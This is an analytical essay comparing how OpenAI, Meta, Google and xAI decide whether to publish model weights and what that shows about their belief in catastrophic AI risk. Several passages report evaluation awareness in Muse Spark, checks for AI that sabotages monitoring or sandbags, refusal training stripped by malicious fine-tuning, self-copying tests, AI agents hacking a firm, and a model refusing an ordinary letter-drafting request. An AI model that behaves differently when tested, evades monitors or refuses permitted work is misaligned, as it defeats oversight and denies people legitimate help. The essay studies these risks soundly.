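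So below the threshold, commercial interest seems to decide what OpenAI publishes. The table doesn't show whether the threshold would stop a release that OpenAI wanted for commercial reasons, because no model in it is both rated High and worth little to sell.

The best evidence that OpenAI takes its thresholds seriously comes from its handling of Astra, a closed model. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large training run until August 28. It also delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen safeguards, though it expected them to interrupt paying customers' legitimate work. These steps cost money while OpenAI was racing well-funded competitors. But Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical, and OpenAI was under pressure to respond visibly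 because its agents had just hacked another firm. I consider the pause and the delays moderate evidence of real concern. Unlike the tests of gpt-oss, they addressed loss of control as well as misuse.

If OpenAI built a model for open release and then cancelled the release because of the model's danger rating, that would be much better evidence. The plan to publish would already be public, so nobody could attribute the cancellation to OpenAI's habit of keeping models closed. OpenAI could also make its threshold more credible by announcing in advance which test scores would stop the next open release.

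Chinese progress may test whether a High rating would really stop OpenAI from publishing a model's weights. As open-weight models from other developers get better at hacking, OpenAI can more easily argue that publishing an equally dangerous one would add little risk. Releasing a model it rated High might then be defensible as a judgment about marginal risk, but High would no longer be the limit. If OpenAI instead held back a finished open model while Chinese companies took the market, that would be good evidence that the limit is real. It may already have held back a successor to gpt-oss for this reason, but it would have good reason to publicize such a sacrifice, and so far it has not.

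## Meta: open releases from leaders who doubted the danger

Meta used to be a much easier case than OpenAI, because from 2023 to 2025 its leaders mostly thought talk of extinction was nonsense and gave away their best language models. Meta has since begun to keep its strongest models closed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now writes that loss of human control is a concern the company has to address.

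### The Llama years

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked them within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023. Anyone could download it, and its license let all but the very largest companies use it for free. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and, in Meta's own tests, performed roughly as well as GPT-4o, then one of the best closed models. The last models in the series, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed many developers.

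Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, was the company's most outspoken skeptic. He told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were "complete B.S."

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave humans a drive to survive and compete, they wrote, but nobody has to build that drive into a machine. LeCun also thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence, because they plan badly and don't understand the physical world.

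The usual reply is that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. In an online debate in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told LeCun that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards and add more if a machine misbehaved. That might work for a model on a company's own servers, but it works much less well for published weights, which the designers can no longer correct. LeCun's reason for being calm about AI therefore partly supports keeping weights private, which he opposed.

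He did fear one kind of catastrophe, the control of AI by a small number of companies. In October 2023 he wrote on X that this would happen if the alarmists got their way.

Zuckerberg was already skeptical in July 2017, when a viewer of his Facebook broadcast asked about Elon Musk's warnings. He said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed in kind and releasing them no longer seemed responsible. He also said that concentrating AI could be as dangerous as making it widely available.

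### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and divided possible harms into unintentional and intentional.

Unintentional harm ranges from bad medical advice to a system that pursues its goal at humanity's expense. He thought open models should be significantly safer in this respect because outsiders can inspect them. The argument is borrowed from open-source software, where programmers read the code and fix its flaws. It only partly applies to models, because researchers can learn things from weights that they couldn't learn from a closed service, but nobody can read 405 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code.

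Zuckerberg distinguished between small groups and states that might cause intentional harm. He expected governments and large companies, with the same models and far more computing power, to hold small groups in check. He thought hostile states would steal closed models anyway, so withholding weights would mostly disadvantage universities, small businesses and allies. He also proposed judging a model by whether it does more harm than a quick web search could. This marginal-risk test is fairly lenient for a model that can answer follow-up questions.

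### When belief and interest point the same way

Meta's open releases were consistent with its leaders' stated view that AI was not very dangerous. But a company with Meta's finances might have done the same whatever its leaders privately thought, so the releases don't prove that they were sincere.

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue. Zuckerberg wrote in the 2024 essay that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its income as it would for closed developers. Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI as well. He also expected outside developers who adopted Llama to improve it and make it cheaper to run. Playing down the danger helped Meta too, because a law requiring licenses for powerful models would have hit open releases hardest.

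Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who sincerely disbelieved in the danger would have an 80% chance of both dismissing it and releasing the model's weights. A leader who was privately worried but followed the company's interest might have a 50% chance of doing both. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so an observer who started at even odds would now see a 62% chance that the disbelief was sincere.

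Zuckerberg and LeCun were probably sincere, and the better evidence for this is when they made their claims. Zuckerberg scoffed at doomsday scenarios almost six years before the first LLaMA, and LeCun published his argument more than three years before it. Neither had an open model to defend at the time.

### Conditions for withholding a model

The company first set out when it would refuse to release a model in February 2025, in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Meta had promised a policy of this kind at an AI summit in Seoul the year before, as had most of its large rivals. It considered catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels:

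- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack plan that could end in catastrophe, and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta would stop developing it.
- High: the model would help significantly with such a plan but not enough to carry it out. Meta would not release it unless it could bring the risk down.
- Moderate: the model would give no significant help. Meta could release it.

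The word "uniquely" gave Meta wide latitude. However dangerous Meta's model was, it would not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model could already enable the same one.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous", and in two respects it was. First, Meta added loss of control as a third kind of catastrophe, meaning that people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Second, it planned to look for early signs of this, such as an AI that sabotages the software monitoring it or behaves better when it recognizes a test.

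Meta also made its baseline for comparison stricter. It now counts an outcome as catastrophic only if people could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". On paper, Meta therefore cannot justify a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous open model, because the baseline excludes such models.

Meta softened its language on development. In 2025 it had promised to stop work on a Critical model if it couldn't reduce the risk. The heading for such models later became "Develop with Mitigations", though Meta still said it would continue only after safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate.

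Meta's rule for models rated High matters most for open weights. Meta may deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce its risk to that of a moderate model. Nearly all safeguards depend on keeping the weights private, so if Meta follows the rule strictly, it should almost never publish the weights of a model it rates High before safeguards.

Zuckerberg had meanwhile become more cautious about releasing models openly. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight", that it would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he added that some models were getting so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those would mostly help competitors.

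### From Llama to Muse

By then Zuckerberg had reorganized Meta's AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Published, 30 billion parameters |
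| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October 15 | Published, 816 billion parameters |

Muse Glimmer is a small model that Meta trained on the outputs of Muse Spark so that it would run on a good home computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) covered the model and a long essay in which Zuckerberg promised more open releases.

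Muse Spark Open is a far bigger step. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each word fragment it writes, which makes it faster than its size suggests. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. The title's claim covers only American models, since several Chinese developers also publish strong ones.

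On the day it published those weights, Meta had still not released the weights of at least four stronger or older models. The most important were Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced three days earlier as its most capable models. Customers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers or its coding tool, and Muse Wonder Full only through the coding tool. Muse Spark 1.3 also remained closed. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the model's weights when it came out. Wang described 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model.

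*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) summarizes Wang's explanation of the policy to Bloomberg. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, but it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and thinks that's good.

Security may be part of the reason, but Meta's finances have changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg could truthfully say that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. By October 2026 Meta was charging developers and subscribers for its best models, so publishing Muse Wonder would have cost it sales. Zuckerberg had written in August that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Version 1.2 arrived after 1.1 in July and before 1.3 in September, so Meta waited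 between six and 14 weeks before giving it away, which is about the lead Zuckerberg wants to protect.

The license is also less generous than before. Anyone may use Muse Glimmer for nearly any purpose, but Muse Spark Open's license limits commercial use. Kitson's article suggested that Meta wanted to benefit from the European Union's lighter rules for open models. That seems an unlikely motive for the larger release because, as Constantin noted, those lighter rules don't cover models that regulators class as carrying systemic risk.

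### Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power

Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, is the fullest account of what Zuckerberg now believes. He lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, government tyranny and loss of human control among the concerns Meta is working on. He also finds it "surprising" that so many people developing AI are full of doom, and says he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to make people largely irrelevant would rush to build it.

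His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however carefully its developers aligned it.
2. If one person, company, government or AI alone held superintelligence, everyone else would be at its mercy.
3. If everybody has superintelligence, people and institutions check one another, as they already do in markets and democracies.
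4. Police and armies stay ahead of criminals, because they have more computing power and sometimes better models.
5. Wide distribution is therefore the main protection, and the "most dangerous scenario" is a leading lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

The second step is the strongest. Many people who fear extinction from AI, including Altman, also fear that a small group could use it to seize power. As Zuckerberg says, absolute rulers have a poor historical record.

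The first step is true but proves less than he needs. He gives the example of an AI model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. People disagree about standardized testing, but almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help start a pandemic. A model that reliably refused to do a few terrible things could satisfy nearly everyone's values on those points, even if it satisfied nobody's values on schools.

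It's also unclear how much of this supports publishing weights. Billions of people could use superintelligence through apps on Meta's servers, and Zuckerberg does plan free versions. By that standard, Muse Wonder is distributed. But Meta could still raise its price, change what the model does or cut off a customer, which is the sort of power over individuals that the essay warns about. Open weights would prevent that. So if fear of concentrated power really governed Meta's decisions, it would be a reason to publish Muse Wonder rather than a version of Muse Spark that Meta had already surpassed.

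### Where attack is easier than defense

In Zuckerberg's first thought experiment, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. This is plausible because a lawsuit has two sides, a judge and rules, so equal skill on both sides roughly cancels out.

Zuckerberg then applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where it is more doubtful. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own software first, and attackers can't use a flaw once it's fixed. He also points out that companies handling recent security incidents, such as Hugging Face, used open models to patch their systems. But defenders have to install the fix on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that missed it, and hospitals and water utilities often run old software for years. Wide access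 to a powerful hacking model could make the world's software much less safe in the first months before eventually making it safer.

Zuckerberg seems to accept some of this. He proposes that labs provide the government with engineers and unfinished versions of new models so it can secure critical systems before a release. This head start would be unnecessary if it were safe to give everyone a model at once. His fourth step also requires defenders to have more power than attackers, which isn't the same as everyone having equal power. Whether a few weeks' head start is enough is an empirical question, and he opposes any fixed review period that might delay American releases.

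Biology is the hardest case for him. A vaccine or a cure can take months to develop and longer to distribute, and a pathogen can spread in the meantime. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could, and that a billion people have an AI that makes it possible. That gives 100 potential attackers. If the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Even at 99.9%, the chance is almost 10%. Giving the other 999,999,900 people the same AI doesn't offset this risk unless it helps them catch the attacker or treat the sick very quickly.

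Zuckerberg answers that governments should control the physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. Both are good ideas whether or not anyone publishes weights. He also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there's little money in it. That should lower one's estimate of how many would try. But another reason it's rare is that the work is hard, and a capable AI would make it easier.

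His last answer is that society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This plan is reasonable for a closed model but fails for an open one, because Meta can't recall the weights and the first harmful example might be a pandemic.

### Whether many agents keep each other under control

Zuckerberg applies the same principle to AI that escapes human control. He wants as many superintelligent agents as possible, each serving a different person or business and checking the others. This would work only if the agents were fairly independent. A billion copies of one Meta model could share a hidden flaw, which would tend to make them fail together. He partly recognizes this problem, since he'd like several labs to supply models with different values.

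He also claims that if billions of people come to use and scrutinize personal agents, "we will have solved alignment" to individuals' interests, because nobody would trust an agent that worked against them. This confuses trust with trustworthiness. An agent could behave well while people were watching and differently once it had more power, and its users might never know. Meta's own *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had ever observed, meaning that the model often recognized when it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, but it makes good behavior weaker evidence of good aims.

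Zuckerberg's essay discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve further. He writes that such a system could theoretically get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. It might then outweigh everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears. To prevent this, he wants people to direct "the significant majority of intelligence". But he also writes that a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI direct a "substantial amount" of computing toward improving itself.

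These two conditions conflict, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *s* be the share of all computing power that goes to self-improving AI, and let *k* be how much more intelligence it gets from each unit. Its share of the world's total artificial intelligence is then

*k* × *s* ÷ (*k* × *s* + 1 − *s*).

If *k* is 100, a self-improving system with 10% of the computing power would have about 92% of the intelligence. To keep 90%, people could allow it only about 0.1% of the computing power, which isn't substantial. The conflict would ease if everyone's personal agents received the same improvements at once. A lab might arrange that, but one that values a two-month lead has a reason not to.

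Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the premise that people would control superintelligence at all. In *Control Inversion* (2025), written before Zuckerberg's essay, he argued that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. He compares a person in charge of such agents to a chief executive who lives many times more slowly than the staff. By the time the executive has read one report, the staff have made months of decisions. The staff therefore run the firm, even if they are all loyal and the executive keeps the title.

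If Aguirre is right, giving everyone a superintelligent agent would create billions of opportunities for power to pass from a person to a machine, and the resulting balance of power would be among machines rather than people. Zuckerberg could reply that agents aligned to their owners would do what the owners want, however fast they ran. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether developers can align such agents. Zuckerberg expects ordinary commercial pressure to solve this problem but offers little evidence that it will. Aguirre's objection is weaker against today's open models, which are not superintelligent and which people can still switch off.

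### Safety testing of Muse Spark Open

Meta devoted three short paragraphs of its October announcement to safety. It said it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It also said that the results showed strong safeguards and that the model met the thresholds for release. The details were in a model card, and a full evaluation report was to be "available soon".

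The announcement doesn't describe any test in which Meta retrained the model to be dangerous, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It also doesn't mention retraining by attackers.

| | gpt-oss | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before safeguards | Below High in every category | Not given in the announcement |
| Test of retraining for misuse | Published for biology and hacking | None in the announcement |
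| Outside critics of the method | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | None named in the announcement |
| Full safety study | Same day as the weights | Promised for later |

Meta's general policy covers part of the gap. Under its April framework, Meta usually tests a version of the model that predates any safeguards, and it tries to estimate the most a model could do with good tools. This resembles the simpler half of OpenAI's method, which was to remove the model's refusals. These tests don't measure what the model could do if someone trained it further on hazardous biology or hacking.

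That omission matters more for Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, because Meta had concerns about the earlier versions. The first version's chemical and biological abilities were probably High before safeguards, according to its safety report. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* could not rule out a High rating before safeguards for chemical and biological weapons or for cyberattacks.

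Meta may have found version 1.2 less dangerous than it had feared, or made it less dangerous. Otherwise it must have relied on safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate, as the announcement's emphasis on additional safety training suggests. But OpenAI's researchers undid that kind of training in gpt-oss with little effort. Under Meta's April rules, a model that is safe only because it refuses requests should not have qualified for an open release. Meta applied what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, however, which may set different thresholds.

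Meta also made retraining easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and for reinforcement learning. Developers have good reasons to want these tools, but OpenAI also used reinforcement learning in its malicious fine-tuning experiments. The model's size offers some protection. It has about seven times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model, so it costs far more to retrain, though a well-funded group could still afford it.

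The company was more forthcoming about Muse Glimmer. Its model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, explains that the model is too weak to count as frontier AI under Meta's framework, but that Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated Glimmer moderate or lower in all three areas, though it inferred two of those ratings from the fact that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark. In biology and chemistry it ran six benchmarks:

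| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3, a larger open model |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 58.9% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored below the larger model on all six tests, though by less than three points on two of them, and Meta concluded that it was unlikely to make new threats possible. This is a sensible judgment about marginal risk, but Meta's own definition of a catastrophic outcome leaves out this kind of comparison with a rival's model. The card also doesn't mention retraining for misuse.

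Meta's record is better than OpenAI's in at least one respect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test in which Meta asked pairs of people to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama 3.1. The model gave them no significant advantage. Meta had therefore tested a question that OpenAI left open for gpt-oss, though only with written plans and not in a laboratory.

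If Meta never tried retraining Muse Spark Open for misuse, that would be evidence that its leaders don't believe in the danger. Under the illustrative figures from the discussion of gpt-oss, a developer whose leaders believe in the danger would skip such a test with probability 0.2, and one whose leaders don't would skip it with probability 0.6, so learning that Meta skipped it would triple the odds of disbelief. But a test's absence from a short announcement is much weaker evidence than knowing the test never took place, and Meta had promised a fuller report.

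### Whether Meta still dismisses the risk

LeCun dismissed the risk, and so did Zuckerberg in 2017, but Meta no longer does. LeCun has left, and Meta's current chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July 2026 appeal to build tools for slowing AI development. The company has a policy on loss of control and has said publicly that some of its models may be highly dangerous without safeguards.

Zuckerberg's own position has changed less. He thinks loss of control is possible and describes one way it could happen. But he remains optimistic, considers biological attacks a worry with few precedents, and thinks slowing American AI would probably do more harm than any specific danger from the technology. He sees catastrophic risk mainly as a risk of concentrated power.

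Zuckerberg has offered one concession that could constrain him. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them, because he doesn't think he or anyone else should decide alone. This check is weaker than it sounds, since he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the board. Still, a chief executive who thought the danger was imaginary would have little need for directors who can object to a launch. If they ever block an open release that he wants, that will be better evidence of Meta's beliefs than the essay is.

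## Google's Gemma and xAI's Grok: publishing smaller or older models

Like Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. Google's open models, called Gemma, are much smaller than its best closed models, called Gemini. xAI has published old versions of Grok, the model behind its chatbot. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, have both warned of catastrophe more plainly than Mark Zuckerberg has. The companies' releases fit those warnings well if they hold back their best models because of the danger, but are little evidence either way if they do it to protect their products.

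### Hassabis on catastrophe and open models

Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, and that October he told the *Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In April 2025 he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that his two main worries were that people would use AI to do harm and that AI systems would become hard to control as they grew more autonomous. That July he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he couldn't put a precise number on the chance of catastrophe, but that it was "definitely non-zero".

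In February 2024, a week after Google released the first Gemma models, Hassabis told Dwarkesh Patel that he hadn't heard people who wanted to open-source everything explain convincingly how to stop criminals or rogue states from repurposing open models. On Google DeepMind's own podcast that August, he called publishing weights a one-way door and suggested that open models could follow the best closed ones after a delay.

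Hassabis warns about open models but has also backed Google's. The technical report *Gemma* (2024) lists him as an executive sponsor of the first models. When Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026, he claimed that no other open models of similar size were as good, according to The Next Web (2026).

### How far Gemma trails Gemini

| Model | Released | Parameters, in billions | Dangerous-capability results in Google's technical report |
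|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | February 2024 | 2 and 7 | None |
| Gemma 2 | June and July 2024 | 2.6, 9 and 27 | Hacking, finding software flaws, weapons knowledge, self-copying, persuasion |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | Weapons knowledge |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 2.3, 4.5, 26 and 31 | None |

In June, Google added a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented as a model for laptops. It appears to be the latest general-purpose Gemma, as newer releases are specialized. CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4, predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). MedGemma 2, announced on December 3, is for building clinical tools (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). According to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026), people had downloaded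 Gemma models more than a billion times by August, up from 400 million when Gemma 4 came out.

Google's closed models have stayed well ahead of Gemma. In February 2024, Google released the first Gemma models and began selling access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the larger Gemma scored 64.3%. In March 2025, Google compared the largest Gemma 3 with Gemini 2.0 Pro, then about five weeks old. Gemma was close in mathematics, at 89.0% against 91.8%, but far behind on the science questions of GPQA, at 42.4% against 64.7%, and on recalling simple facts, at 10.0% against 44.3%. Later that month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.0% on GPQA.

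The largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3% on GPQA in April 2026, about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a similar result. The two models also scored similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, at 19.5% for Gemma 4 and 18.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 91.9% on GPQA and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam in November 2025. On these tests, Google's smaller models therefore perform like its older ones. The lag fits Hassabis's idea of a delay, but Google says it makes Gemma small so that the models can run on phones, laptops and single graphics processors.

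### Fewer published tests as Gemma improved

In its first Gemma report, Google wrote that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent" and that it was being cautious because the release was irreversible. It published the models anyway, reasoning that they would have a negligible effect on overall risk because people already had access to stronger systems. Google repeated this argument about marginal risk for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It also wrote in 2024 that it might explore longer testing or staggered releases as capabilities advanced.

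Google's fullest set of danger tests is in *Gemma 2* (2024). Its researchers tested the 27-billion-parameter model in several ways:

- In hacking, the model solved 34 of 76 easier capture-the-flag challenges, against 62 for the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one of 13 harder ones.
- It did little better than chance on most tests of finding security flaws in code.
- On multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, Google judged its knowledge to be low.
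- It failed all ten tasks related to copying itself onto other machines and acquiring resources. The easiest was to install a Bitcoin wallet.
- When the researchers secretly told it to get volunteers to click a suspicious link, 34% of them did, against 36% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For Gemma 3, Google reported only the multiple-choice questions about weapons, and again judged the model's knowledge to be low. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. For Gemma 4, Google reported no dangerous-capability results. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models", so Google may have run such tests privately, but the results it describes are about content such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. By contrast, Google's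 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long sections on weapons and hacking, and covers independent testing and whether the model underperformed on purpose.

Google's argument for testing only the stronger model is partly reasonable. If Gemini can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker model that Google built with similar methods probably can't either. But outsiders can retrain Gemma however they like, which they can't do with Gemini. A fair test would therefore compare Gemini with a maliciously fine-tuned Gemma, much as OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. None of the four Gemma reports describes hostile fine-tuning. An attacker may not even need to remove the training that teaches Gemma to refuse requests, because Google also publishes base versions that haven't been through it.

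The argument also fails when the stronger model is itself too dangerous. On September 30, 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). If Argon had passed a test, the result would have been useful evidence that a future Gemma was safe. But Google is reluctant to release Argon, so it can't be used as that evidence, and a Gemma based on the Gemini 4 generation would need its own tests.

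The lack of published tests matters more for Gemma 4 than it did for its predecessors. Its largest version scored 84.3% on GPQA, compared with 80.1% for gpt-oss in OpenAI's own testing. When compressed, it takes up about 19 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good gaming computer, and it is small enough to retrain fairly cheaply. Google had some excuse for not publishing tests, because Gemma 4 came out eight months after gpt-oss and bigger open models were ahead of it. In June 2026, seven Chinese open-weight models ranked above it on Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The marginal risk was therefore probably small, but a ranking based on which answers people prefer is weak evidence of that.

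### Google's rule for publishing weights

Google DeepMind has had a policy on severe risks since May 2024. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out 15 days after Gemma 4. It defines "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Under the framework, a model poses an acceptable risk if it reaches none of these levels and none of the lower "tracked" levels that Google added in this version.

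A model that reaches a critical level normally needs safeguards on how people use it and security to prevent theft of its weights. Publishing the weights makes that security pointless, so Google wrote an exception that lets it forgo the recommended security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Google would still have to show that its safeguards on use had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which is hard for open weights. But when it assesses misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, for example, Google says its own release would probably add little risk. Google could therefore publish a model past a critical level because a competitor had already published a similar one. Meta's written policy from the same month excludes that comparison.

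Google might not use the exception, and it could have good reasons if it did. For instance, a model that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers. But Google has set no capability level at which it must keep weights private. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Because the rule depends so heavily on judgment, it is weak evidence of what Google's leaders would refuse to publish.

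### Musk's estimates and xAI's first release

Musk has been warning about AI since at least 2014, when he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He signed the pause letter of March 2023, then announced xAI that July. He did not sign the extinction statement, but two of xAI's founders did. He has since put numbers on the danger several times:

- In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit in California, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%.
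- In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad".
- In February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

These are very high probabilities for someone building the technology. Musk explains his involvement partly by saying that he expects AI to arrive anyway and would rather take part. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he'd at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone with that attitude might publish a model despite sincerely believing in the danger, so his statements are better evidence of what he believes than of how cautious he'll be.

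xAI published its first weights in the same month as the Abundance Summit. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, described Grok-1 as a 314-billion-parameter model in a 318-gigabyte file, which probably needed 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The license, Apache 2.0, let anyone use the model for almost anything. xAI had finished training this version in October 2023 and had not fine-tuned it for any particular task. That means it had no refusal training for anyone to remove, and xAI published no tests of dangerous capabilities with it.

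Grok-1 was a weak model by the time xAI released its weights. It scored 73% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, according to xAI's figures from November 2023. People had been using GPT-4 for a year without a catastrophe, though OpenAI could monitor them and xAI could not monitor the users of Grok-1. Someone with Musk's estimate of the danger could reasonably think that releasing Grok-1 added almost nothing to it.

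### A promise to publish superseded models

Musk made this a policy when he launched Grok 3 in February 2025. He said xAI would open-source each version once the next one was fully out, and would release Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published the weights that August, after Grok 4 had come out. Musk called the published model Grok 2.5 and described it as "our best model last year", in a post reproduced in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. He promised to open-source Grok 3 in about six months.

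| Model | First offered to users | Weights published | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | xAI's own, with restrictions |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | None yet |

On February 8, 2026, Musk answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available (TechBriefly, 2026). xAI does not appear to have done so since, so Musk has apparently broken his promise for this model, though he kept it, late, for another. In August the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released a new closed flagship (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), when its best published model was about two years old.

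The delay in publishing Grok 3 is unlikely to be because the model is dangerous. It was one of the best models in early 2025, but open-weight models had overtaken it long before the end of 2026. A company that publishes old models for goodwill may lose interest when nobody is pressing it to publish. Publishing also takes some engineering work and might reveal methods that xAI still uses.

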